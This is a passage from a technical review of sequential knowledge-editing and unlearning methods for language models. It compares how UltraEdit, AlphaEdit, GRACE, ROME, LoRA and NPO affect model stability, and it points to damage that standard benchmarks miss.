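The mechanisms described so far suggest that each edit leaves a model slightly less able to handle the next one. *More Edits, More Stable* presents the strongest evidence against this. It reports that, with one family of editors, edits work better after thousands of earlier ones, and a model can take 2 million edits without an obvious breakdown. Other researchers got much worse results from two of these editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, in sequences of only about 20,000 edits.

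### How lifelong normalization works

UltraEdit (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) skips the slow search for a new value vector. For each fact, it runs the model once and records two vectors, the key k that enters the edited matrix and the gradient g, which shows how small changes in the matrix's output would affect the model's error on the new answer. Moving the output against the gradient makes the new answer more likely.

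The editor also keeps a running mean m and a running standard deviation s for each entry of the gradients it has seen. Lifelong normalization uses them to put every new gradient on a common scale:

g̃ = (g − m) / s

With each batch of n facts, which brings the total so far to N, the editor first updates the mean:

m_new = m_old + (n/N) × (batch mean − m_old)

It updates s in a similar way, then computes the weight change

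ΔW = VKᵀ (KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where K holds the batch's keys side by side and V holds the normalized gradients, reversed in sign and multiplied by a step size.

This closely resembles MEMIT's formula, except that V replaces the gaps between desired and current values. Norm-anchor scaling interrupts a feedback loop in which a larger matrix leads the search to longer new values. UltraEdit doesn't search for new values, and dividing by s keeps its typical step about the same size even if the gradients grow.

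Subtracting the mean removes any change to the weights that all the edits have in common. If one entry of the gradient averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a fact with 0.012 in that entry gets a normalized value of 1, and a fact with 0.008 gets −1. Without the subtraction, both facts would move the weights in the same direction, and these changes would add up over thousands of edits.

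RLEdit, from *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), passes the normalized gradients to a separately trained network that helps compute the weight change. MEND does this too, but its network stays fixed while each edit changes the model, so the network becomes less suited to the model as edits accumulate. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train its network on whole sequences of edits, with editing losses as the reward, so the network also learns to edit a model that has already changed. Normalization alone doesn't prevent collapse, since MEND also normalizes its gradients and still collapses.

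### What removing it does

*More Edits, More Stable* tested StableEdit, its own refinement of UltraEdit, by inserting facts into Mistral. Without normalization, the edits failed to take effect and the model stayed intact. Edit success fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which the paper calls a "dramatic collapse", but the unedited model also scored 39.1%. The other four scores matched the unedited model's to within 0.03 points.

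The likely reason is that the raw gradients are tiny. Their variance is typically 0.0001 or less even in the direction where they vary most, so normalization makes them at least a hundred times larger. Without normalization, the weights barely change unless the step size is raised. A fairer test would have raised the step size to compensate and checked whether the model collapsed.

In a more informative experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the normalization but stopped updating the running statistics during 20,000 ZsRE edits. Average edit success across three models fell from 84.5% to 1.1%, and locality fell from 41.3% to 0.07%. This shows that the editor needs to update its statistics as the model changes.

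### Do earlier edits help later ones?

*More Edits, More Stable* compared two runs of editing Llama 3 with UltraEdit and RLEdit. One made 20,000 edits in 200 steps of 100. The other started from the unedited model and made only the second half of those edits. These later edits worked better in the full run, though they should have worked worse if every edit left the model harder to edit.

The two runs differed in their running statistics as well as their weights. The full run reached the later edits with well-calibrated statistics, while the shorter run had to build them from scratch. StableEdit helps separate these effects because it begins with a warm-up of 2,000 extra edits. Removing the warm-up lowered edit success in Mistral by about two points. Another variant used 100 examples to update the statistics without changing any weights, and its scores differed from those of the full method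 by only 0.52 points on average across three models and three datasets.

The benefit seems to come from the editor's records rather than the edited weights, so the experiment doesn't show that editing a model makes it easier to edit. But 2,000 earlier edits can do very little harm to later ones, which is enough to refute the claim that damage must compound with every method.

### What the theorem proves and assumes

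*More Edits, More Stable* also offers a mathematical explanation. It divides each gradient into the average over all possible edits and a remainder specific to one fact. The weight change then has two parts, one from the specific remainders and one from any error in the estimated average. The theorem reaches three conclusions:

- The part caused by estimation error shrinks towards zero as the estimate improves.
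- The expected squared norm of the specific part never exceeds a fixed limit.
- Changes made at different steps become nearly orthogonal (at right angles) on average, provided that the facts are unrelated.

These conclusions limit each change but not the total. If T changes each have norm u and are at right angles to one another, their sum has norm u√T. Ten thousand changes would then move the weights 100 times as far as one change, compared with 10,000 times as far if they all pointed the same way. The total still grows, but far more slowly than in the exponential feedback loop.

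The theorem assumes that every edit comes independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that gradients vary smoothly with the weights and that their spread stays within fixed limits. The most demanding assumption is that the drift in the gradients' true mean and covariance at step t shrinks faster than 1/t.

This last assumption takes for granted much of the stability the theorem is meant to explain. The paper argues that small weight changes keep the drift small, which keeps the statistics accurate and the next changes small. But the theorem proves only that the changes stay below a limit, and changes of constant size could cause a constant amount of drift.

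The true drift is not observable, so the paper tracks changes in the running estimates, which do become small. That is weak evidence about the true drift, because each new batch counts for less in a running average. After 1,000 equal batches, a new batch has a weight of only 0.001, so the average would barely move even if the true mean kept jumping around within a fixed range.

To test a change in the distribution of edits, one experiment applied 20,000 edits from one set of factual questions to Llama 3, then 400 from ZsRE. Edit success on those 400 was 89.5%, compared with 93.3% for StableEdit without the switch. This is reassuring, but both sets contain short factual questions. Switching from facts to something like refusals of harmful requests would be a much harder test.

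### Sequences of up to 2 million edits

Gu and colleagues extended UltraEdit's runs to 1 million edits, and the 2026 journal version of *UltraEdit* reports 2 million. The table gives their results for Mistral, in per cent, with the unedited model's scores taken from *More Edits, More Stable*. FEVER is a set of claims to judge true or false, and UltraEditBench has over 2 million questions that Gu and colleagues built from Wikidata, an online database of facts. The shorter runs had 20,000 edits, or about 17,000 for WikiBigEdit.

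| Dataset | Longer run | Success: unedited | Shorter run | Longer run | Locality: unedited | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 100,000 | 44.5 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| FEVER | 100,000 | 0.4 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 2.0 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 39.1 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 41.6 | 46.1 | 55.4 |
| UltraEditBench | 1,000,000 | 30.8 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 31.1 | 67.3 | 76.0 |

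Edit success declined by a few points at most, so these runs contradict the idea that a model of this size can withstand only a few thousand edits. The locality scores are harder to interpret. If the edits had left unrelated answers alone, the score would not have changed, but it more than doubled on UltraEditBench. The score measures agreement with the dataset's answers, and the edits probably taught the model to answer in the dataset's style. The clearest example is FEVER, where the unedited model scored 2% on a question with two possible answers, so it rarely gave either answer in the expected form. A higher score from matching the style can hide the loss of many answers that the model used to get right.

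Tests of general ability covered only a small part of these sequences. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3 on MMLU and three language-understanding tasks over 20,000 ZsRE edits and found almost no change. *More Edits, More Stable* ran its GLUE tests up to 30,000 edits, 1.5% of its longest run. We therefore don't know what a million edits do to arithmetic, reasoning or refusals.

### One edit at a time

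These long runs changed the weights once per 100 facts. Liu and colleagues changed them after every fact, for 20,877 facts from CounterFact and 19,086 from ZsRE. The table gives edit success and locality at the end of each sequence. "AlphaEdit, rescaled" is AlphaEdit with norm-anchor scaling.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact success | CounterFact locality | ZsRE success | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
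| Llama 3 | Unedited | 7.2 | 89.8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| | UltraEdit | 60.1 | 43.9 | 77.6 | 50.3 |
| | RLEdit | 65.4 | 47.9 | 81.6 | 27.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 50.0 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.0 | 60.4 | 93.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Unedited | 12.6 | 86.2 | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| | UltraEdit | 63.0 | 40.3 | 65.8 | 28.2 |
| | RLEdit | 75.5 | 46.1 | 93.8 | 35.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 69.0 | 97.3 | 40.2 |
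| | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 90.4 | 73.2 | 96.8 | 42.5 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.1 | 83.7 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| | UltraEdit | 56.3 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 28.2 |
| | RLEdit | 78.1 | 48.8 | 70.5 | 24.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.7 | 86.1 | 21.8 |
| | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.7 | 60.8 | 92.1 | 22.2 |

After nearly 21,000 CounterFact edits with UltraEdit, Llama 3 rated the new object as more likely than the true one for 60.1% of the edited subjects. It did the same in 56.1% of the tests on neighbouring subjects, where the true object should have remained more likely. The model hardly distinguished between facts that were supposed to change and facts that were supposed to stay the same, so the 60.1% figure alone overstates how well the edits worked.

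AlphaEdit's results depend most on the model. On ZsRE, it nearly destroyed Llama 3 but had the highest success rate of any editor on Qwen2.5. UltraEdit's ZsRE scores for Qwen2.5 and GPT-J are identical to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

Liu and colleagues also ran GLUE throughout the CounterFact sequence. With rescaling, AlphaEdit kept most of Llama 3's scores steady to the end, though paraphrase detection declined noticeably. Without rescaling, the scores fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits. They did not run this test on UltraEdit or RLEdit, so it remains unknown how those two editors affect general ability when they edit one fact at a time.

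### Why the results disagree

The next table compares edit success on ZsRE after about 20,000 edits. The figures for batches of 100 come from *More Edits, More Stable*, and those for single edits come from Liu and colleagues.

| Editor | Llama 3: batches | Llama 3: single | Qwen2.5: batches | Qwen2.5: single | GPT-J: batches | GPT-J: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 77.6 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 78.0 | 65.8 |
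| RLEdit | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 22.3 | 16.3 | 97.3 | 50.2 | 86.1 |

Batch size plausibly explains UltraEdit's results, which were 12 to 16 points worse with single edits in all three models. Batching lets the editor fit 100 facts together and requires far fewer changes to the weights. One million edits in batches of 100 require 10,000 changes, about half as many as Liu and colleagues made with their 20,877 single edits. If damage depends on how often the weights change, the million-edit run was a shorter test than theirs, despite having more edits.

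Liu and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by making 10,000 ZsRE edits using AlphaEdit with rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, the success rate was 72.4% with one edit per step and 97.1% with 500. In Llama 3, the difference was one point. Qwen2.5 appeared to gain 26 points from batching, but its success rate with one edit per step was 72.2% in this test and 96.8% in the main test, which was almost twice as long. More edits should not have raised the score that much, so some other setting probably differed between the tests.

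Batch size can't explain AlphaEdit's results, because single edits were much worse for Llama 3 and much better for the other two models. *More Edits, More Stable* used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which may explain part of the difference but not the gap in GPT-J. Implementation details probably matter too, since Gu and colleagues report 74.3% for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 with the same dataset, batch size and number of edits that gave 86.1% in *More Edits, More Stable*.

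The choice of dataset also favours some editors. UltraEdit did worst on CounterFact, and the two papers with the longest runs both leave that dataset out. Gu and colleagues omitted it because they considered it too small for large-scale tests, although its 21,919 facts would have been enough for their runs of 20,000. CounterFact is also the harder test, because editors must insert false facts and the locality questions cover closely related subjects.

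### Tests closer to real use

Keeping a model up to date means inserting true facts in the order they change. *WikiBigEdit* simulates this with more than 500,000 questions about real changes in Wikidata, arranged in eight successive periods. Besides the usual reworded and unrelated questions, it includes questions written in the style of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. A subset of 17,541 examples also has two-step questions, in which the answer to the first step is the subject of the second.

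A model can learn most of its edits and still lose the ability to answer the two-step questions. After about 17,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 63.2% of the edited questions but correctly answered only 0.01% of the two-step ones, down from 26.4% before editing. UltraEdit and StableEdit did not cause this loss. With StableEdit, the model gave the new answer to 81.2% of the edited questions and correctly answered 35.0% of the two-step ones. Even then, most of the new facts seem to be of little use for reasoning.

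Normalization doesn't always prevent a late decline. In the 500,000-edit run on Qwen2.5, UltraEdit's performance dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits. StableEdit remained much steadier and finished with an edit success of 69.2%, compared with 62.7% for UltraEdit.

Liu and colleagues used the same dataset for 32,541 single edits. ENCORE, the norm-limiting version of MEMIT, collapsed at about 25,000. Its edit success at the end was 4.8%, compared with 76.8% when rescaling was added. ENCORE would have looked stable if the test had stopped at 20,000 edits, so any method that hasn't yet collapsed might still do so with more edits.

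The dataset makes the edits realistic, but the scoring may not be. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that every method succeeds less often when the model has to write its own answer without help from the tester. *More Edits, More Stable* acknowledges this criticism but uses the standard measures so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. Its success rates over hundreds of thousands of edits may therefore overstate how often a user would see the new answer.

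### Leaving the original weights alone

Some editing methods avoid cumulative damage to the weights by leaving them unchanged. GRACE stores its edits in a memory attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, taken from the model's hidden state on the edited question, and a value that produces the new answer. When a later input's hidden state is close enough to a stored key, GRACE substitutes the stored value for the layer's normal output. Otherwise, the model runs as before. A developer can undo an edit by deleting its entry, but the memory grows with every new fact.

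*Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) found that GRACE preserved general ability over 100 edits but generalised poorly to other wordings. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. On CounterFact, edit success was 99.1%, and locality was 88.4%, almost as high as in the unedited model. But the paraphrase score was only 10.2%, up from 9.4% before editing, so the new facts had almost no effect unless the question used the original wording.

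On ZsRE, GRACE lowered the share of reworded questions that Llama 3 answered correctly from 35.1% to 1.8%. The model's score on unrelated questions also fell, from 32.1% to 17.5%. One possible reason is that GRACE retrieved stored values for questions they didn't belong to. The original weights were untouched, so removing the memory would restore the model. But while the memory is in use, a growing collection of entries can interfere with answers that nobody meant to change.

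## Damage that the usual tests do not detect

Claims that a model still works after thousands of edits usually rest on edit success, paraphrase scores, locality and perhaps a few benchmarks. Whether damage is hidden depends on which tests a developer runs, and one more benchmark may reveal it.

Some damage goes unnoticed only because nobody ran an ordinary check such as perplexity or MMLU. Other damage barely changes the results of those checks, and finding it takes a test designed for the damaged ability.

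### A ruined model with perfect locality

While searching for single edits that cause collapse, Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, changing the maker of Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit got a perfect locality score of 1, but the model's perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, and its PIQA score fell from 70.8% to 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another edit, which moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity at 68 and the PIQA score at 70.8%.

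Two other common measures were no better. Consistency, which compares the model's writing with reference texts, was higher for the ruined model (69 against 44). Fluency, which checks for repetition, was only slightly lower (612 against 643), because nonsense doesn't have to be repetitive.

The locality score doesn't detect this damage because each edit is tested on very few questions, and each requires only a short completion. Averaging over many edits doesn't help. Even if all 77 CounterFact edits that collapsed GPT-2 XL had scored zero on locality, the average would have fallen by less than 0.4 percentage points.

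Yang and colleagues recommend checking perplexity instead. They used various edits to produce 23 damaged versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from near normal to about 50,000. Higher perplexity was associated with lower scores on every task they tried, and a sample of 50 sentences was enough for a quick check. They propose using perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to measure ability precisely.

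### Collapse with every edit in place

A long series of edits can produce the same mismatch. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits to instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Anand used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, and ran LoRA at an aggressive setting and a gentle one.

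Three of the five main pairings of model and editor fell to about chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral, and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. These models still favoured every new answer, unlike the broken models that score about 50% on CounterFact.

The AlphaEdit collapse depended on the order of the edits. Qwen's MMLU score fell to 27.5% and 24.5% under two orders, but only to 51.8% under a third. After 100 edits, the model had scored between 62.5% and 63.3% under all three orders, about the same as before editing. A developer who ran MMLU only once, early in the sequence, would have missed the later drop.

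### Choosing between memory and a document

Anand's main experiment tested for damage that MMLU itself might miss. Many deployed models use a retriever, a search system that adds relevant documents to the prompt. When a document contradicts information stored in the model, the answer has to favour one or the other. Locality tests don't cover these conflicts, because their questions come without documents.

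For each test fact, Anand recorded the answer that the unedited model remembered and chose a competing answer. The measure compares the probabilities of the two after the model has read a passage:

A = log P(the answer in the passage) − log P(the other answer)

Suppose a model has stored Ankara as a broadcaster's location, and a passage places the broadcaster in Izmir. If the model gives Izmir a probability of 0.4 and Ankara 0.1, A is log 4, or about 1.4, and the model follows the passage. If it gives Izmir 0.01 and Ankara 0.5, A is about −3.9, and the model keeps its stored answer. The absolute value of A shows how strongly the model favors the answer it chooses.

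Each fact came with four passages, one of which matched the model's memory. The other three gave the same competing answer, one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one as a false claim backed by an unsupported appeal to authority. A good model should accept the update and reject the false claims. It can distinguish them only by their wording, so the test measures how well the model uses cues about reliability, not whether it can check the facts.

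None of the test facts shared a subject with any edit. Anand started with 500 facts and kept the 174 that the unedited Qwen recalled correctly and confidently with all three prompt templates. Any change in the results therefore involves facts that the model originally knew and that no edit targeted.

### How the area under the risk-coverage curve works

After 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA, the standard deviation of A on plain false claims had fallen by 36%. The average is a poor measure of this change. In a pilot run, A rose for some facts and fell for others. These changes partly cancelled out, so the average fell by 2.7 while the median fell by 6.1.

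A narrower spread isn't necessarily harmful, since halving every value of A would leave every choice the same. To measure harm, Anand used selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough and passes other questions to a person. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its risk. Plotting risk at every level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the area under it for N questions as

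AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Lower is better.

A hypothetical model answers four questions and gets one wrong. The table shows its cumulative error rate after each answer, ordered from most to least confident.

| Questions answered | Least confident answer is wrong | Most confident answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
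| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Area under the curve | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but only in the first can the system avoid the error by declining to answer the question it is least sure about.

This differs from calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Luo and colleagues point out that neither guarantees the other. A model can rank its answers perfectly while overstating its confidence in all of them. A well-calibrated model can still be more confident in some wrong answers than in some right ones.

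*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the measure gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In the example, moving one error from last place to first makes the area more than eight times as large. The paper's alternative divides the number of errors by all N questions instead of only those answered, and the same move would increase its area only fourfold, from 0.06 to 0.25. The original measure also mixes overall accuracy with the quality of the ranking, so it can rise because accuracy fell or because the ranking got worse.

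### The same MMLU score, much worse choices

The table gives Anand's results for Qwen. The spread is the standard deviation of A on plain false claims, relative to the unedited model. The random changes are controls, in which Anand added low-rank noise to the same layers instead of real edits.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
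| Random, same norm as the edits | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Random, most severe | 37.25 | 26.0 | not given | 0.088 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00 | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the area under the curve about 20 times as much as random noise of the same norm. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of choices the model was most confident about. The overall error rate rose much less, and Anand estimates that accuracy alone understates the harm about threefold.

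The identical MMLU scores do not rule out a small loss of general ability. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. If so, the model answered 251 correctly both times, though not necessarily the same 251, and each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Perplexity, however, nearly tripled with gentle LoRA, mostly in the first 100 edits. Noise of the same norm hardly affected perplexity, making it a poor match for the amount of damage, so Anand also tried noise at five strengths. The strongest brought perplexity close to gentle LoRA's and cut MMLU to 37.25%, but still raised the area under the curve less than gentle LoRA or MEMIT did. General damage from random noise evidently can't explain the whole effect.

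Perplexity would have shown that gentle LoRA had changed the model, but not what kind of harm it had done. Gentle LoRA's perplexity was almost the same as that of the AlphaEdit model, which had collapsed on MMLU. MEMIT harmed the model's choices about as much as gentle LoRA did, but raised perplexity by only 17%. Calibration on MMLU didn't help either, since the average calibration error was 0.296 before editing and 0.299 after gentle LoRA.

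### What the model has lost

Anand concludes that editing damages a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad. One reason for this conclusion is that gentle LoRA and MEMIT did about the same harm even though they pushed the model in opposite directions. Gentle LoRA made it rely more on its memory, lowering the median of A by 8.5, while MEMIT made it rely slightly more on documents, raising the median by 1.7. The similar harm suggests that a preference for memory or for documents isn't the whole problem.

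The comparison between MEMIT and the noise that did slightly more damage to MMLU scores supports this. The noise raised the median of A by 1.25, nearly as much as MEMIT did. But MEMIT reduced the spread much more than the noise did, by an extra 0.37 on plain false claims (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.45) and about 0.25 on updates and false appeals to authority. There was no clear difference on passages that agreed with the model's memory.

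These results don't fully establish that the model has lost information about which passages are reliable. If editing halved every value of A and then lowered them all by the same amount, the spread would shrink and the model would start rejecting genuine updates, which could raise the area under the curve. But the passages would keep their order from most to least believed, so a developer could repair the choices by moving the threshold between accepting and rejecting. Testing a new threshold on the edited model would show how much of the harm can be repaired this way.

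The effect may also come from further training in general rather than from new facts. Anand tested this with shuffled edits, which train the model to pair each subject with the answer from another fact. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, shuffled edits shrank the spread as much as real ones, so Anand treats that result as a side effect of fine-tuning. Anand reports no such test for gentle LoRA. With MEMIT, 1,000 shuffled edits damaged the model too badly for a useful comparison.

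*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) gives another reason to suspect fine-tuning. The study covered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Including more documents in the training examples made the models better at using helpful documents but generally less reliable when a document was wrong or missing. If ordinary fine-tuning can change how a model treats evidence, the risk extends beyond fact editing. MEMIT's results show that editing with a formula can also cause this change.

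### Accuracy with a real retriever

Scoring two fixed answers is a narrow test, so Anand also had the models write their own answers using retrieved documents. The collection contained one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. Every model received the same top three documents from the retriever, so differences in accuracy could come only from the models.

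The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly (103 of 174). After 1,000 edits, accuracy was 47.1% with gentle LoRA (82 correct), 45.4% with MEMIT (79) and 2.9% with AlphaEdit (5). The test was deliberately severe, because every question came with all three competing documents. If these were the same 174 facts, the unedited model had known every answer without documents and still got 71 wrong after reading them. The loss of 12 to 14 points with gentle LoRA and MEMIT is substantial, but probably larger than users would see with ordinary searches, where documents conflict less often.

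Anand reports that the rise in the area under the curve correctly ranked five saved models by retrieval accuracy. The measure doesn't separate the two editors that matter most here, since gentle LoRA had a slightly larger rise but also slightly higher accuracy. Their accuracy differed by only three questions, so this is weak evidence against using the measure as a rough warning.

A is less useful for predicting which answers will be wrong. For gentle LoRA, it predicted the failing facts moderately well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For MEMIT it scored 0.51, worse than the unedited model's confidence (0.60).

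### No single layer is responsible

MEMIT changes one matrix in each of five layers, so Anand could save the five changes and apply them to a fresh model in different combinations. Applying all five reduced the spread of A to 0.62 of its original value. Applying any one alone had almost no effect, leaving the spread between 0.97 and 1.03. Applying any four gave a spread between 0.79 and 0.85, so leaving out one layer's change prevented about half the damage.

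The five separate effects add up to a reduction of about 0.03, compared with 0.38 when Anand made the changes together. Someone who inspected the layers one at a time would have found nothing wrong. However, the result concerns changes made in different layers and doesn't show whether earlier edits make later ones more harmful.

The harm may appear only once MEMIT's total change is large enough, and each layer supplies only part of that total. This explanation is simpler than an interaction between particular layers, and applying all five changes at a fifth of their strength would test it. If the spread stayed near 1, size alone could explain why single layers seemed harmless.

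### How far the finding extends

Anand repeated the gentle LoRA test under several conditions. The size of the effect varied, but noise of the same norm had almost no effect in any condition.

| Condition | Test facts | Rise in AURC: gentle LoRA | Rise in AURC: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test on Qwen | 174 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| No relations shared with the edits | 196 | 0.118 | 0.002 |
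| Reworded questions | 108 | 0.135 | 0.001 |
| ZsRE facts | 66 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Mistral | 167 | 0.090 | 0.004 |

Applying the same 1,000 edits to Mistral in three different orders gave rises of 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047. These results are good evidence that the effect occurs in a second model, but they vary too much to establish its size. On Qwen, two orders of MEMIT edits gave much closer results, 0.102 and 0.107. All the tests used models of about 7 billion parameters. The ZsRE sample is too small to show more than the direction of the effect.

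### Low confidence in the new facts

Editing can also distort a model's confidence in the facts it was supposed to learn. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, edited ten models and compared the probability each model gave its answers with how often those answers were right. Their miscalibration score amounts to average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative score means the model is underconfident.

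The table gives these scores in percentage points for ROME, using reworded prompts about false facts from Wikidata.

| Model | Base: before | Base: after | Tuned: before | Tuned: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | −3.2 | −10.4 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 7.6 | −14.3 | 13.2 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | −12.3 | −14.3 | 3.8 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −3.1 | −15.7 | −1.6 | −12.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | −1.5 | −2.1 | 5.3 | −0.5 |

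The score fell in all ten models, though barely in base Mistral. Tuning for conversation had usually made the models more confident, so in the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, the drop partly offset this increase and calibration improved.

Differences in prompt wording can explain why this finding seems to conflict with the unusually high probabilities that Gupta and colleagues measured for edited facts. With the original wording, edited Llama 3 was right 98.6% of the time, with an average confidence of about 94%. With reworded prompts, accuracy fell to 69.0% and confidence to about 55%. The edit raises the model's confidence for the wording used to make it, but confidence falls more than accuracy when the wording changes.

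The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because Hasegawa and colleagues tested the old answer before editing and the new answer afterward. Qwen2.5 never gave the expected old answer, so its score before editing could not have been negative. They also found that IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights, made most of the models more underconfident. Underconfidence can therefore increase without damage to the weights. They did not test multiple edits, so it is unknown whether underconfidence grows over a sequence of them.

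Underconfidence is a practical problem even when the answers are right. A customer service system that sends uncertain answers to human staff would send them a larger number of correct answers, so the edits would save less work than expected from their success rate.

### Tests that would have caught each loss

Adding standard benchmarks helps detect damage only if they cover the abilities at risk. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on new knowledge consistently harmed only instruction following, mathematics and code. Across four models, these were also the only tasks that had clearly improved during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Some other scores rose after fine-tuning, with one model going from 47.4% to 53.9% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

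The paper suggests that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its state before post-training. If so, a developer who ran only knowledge and reasoning benchmarks might see no loss, or even a gain. Developers also train refusals during post-training, and long sequences of edits can weaken those too. A test set for patched models should therefore cover what post-training added.

| Loss | Tests that missed it, or would have | Tests that would have caught it |
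|---|---|---|
| Collapse after the Motion edit | Locality, consistency, fluency | Perplexity, PIQA |
| Collapse after 1,000 edits | Edit success, locality | MMLU, repeated during the sequence |
| Worse choices between memory and documents | Edit success, locality, MMLU | Questions with conflicting documents, scored by confidence |
| Low confidence in edited facts | Edit success | Signed calibration score on reworded prompts |
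| Loss of skills from post-training | Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | Instruction-following, mathematics and coding tests |

Developers also use test scores to choose an editor's settings, which can make hidden damage more likely. Anand chose the gentle LoRA settings for their edit success and locality, and that process would not have ruled out settings that harmed the model's use of documents. Keeping some tests out of the selection process would give a fairer check, if they cover abilities the other tests don't.

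## Repeated removal of knowledge from a model

The experiments described so far mostly inserted new facts. Unlearning instead removes information such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, and removal requests can keep arriving for as long as a model is in use. For unlearning, researchers have compared a series of removals from one model with the same removals made separately on fresh models. This comparison is needed to tell whether the damage compounds or just adds up. The evidence comes from research models. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), found no commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning.

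### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent, which reverses normal training, has no natural stopping point because it lowers the logarithm of the unwanted text's probability, which can fall without limit. Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved that for a simple logistic model, under certain conditions on the data, the gradient on the weights never drops below a fixed size.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) starts with the same push but multiplies it by

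w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the passage's current probability divided by its original probability, and β controls how quickly the push fades. At the start, r and w are both 1. If β is 0.1, w has fallen to 0.18 by the time the passage is ten billion times less likely. That takes less than it seems, because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A tenfold drop for each of ten tokens is enough.

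A retain set adds a second term to the error:

total error = forget error + λ × retain error

The retain term, weighted by λ, can be the ordinary training error on text the model should still know or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text.

Even one removal can badly damage the knowledge a model is supposed to keep. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, trained Llama 2 on recent BBC news articles, removed some of them, and asked it questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. It scored 55.2% on these questions before the removal. Gradient ascent and NPO both reduced the score to zero when used without a retain set. With the prediction penalty, the score was 44.8% for gradient ascent and 45.4% for NPO, but more of the unwanted text remained in the model.

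### The same removals in sequence and alone

Wuerkaixi and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After training a model on these authors, they made it forget five groups of four authors, one group at a time, using NPO with ordinary training on a retain set. Before each removal, they measured the probability that the model gave to the answers about to be removed. This probability had already fallen substantially, although no earlier request had covered those authors.

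They then removed each group from a fresh copy of the starting model. They adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, until each removal was about as thorough as the matching one in the sequence. They measured thoroughness by the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. For the same degree of forgetting, removals in the sequence harmed general performance more, and the harm per request increased as the sequence went on. Removing the groups together also did much less harm than removing them in turn.

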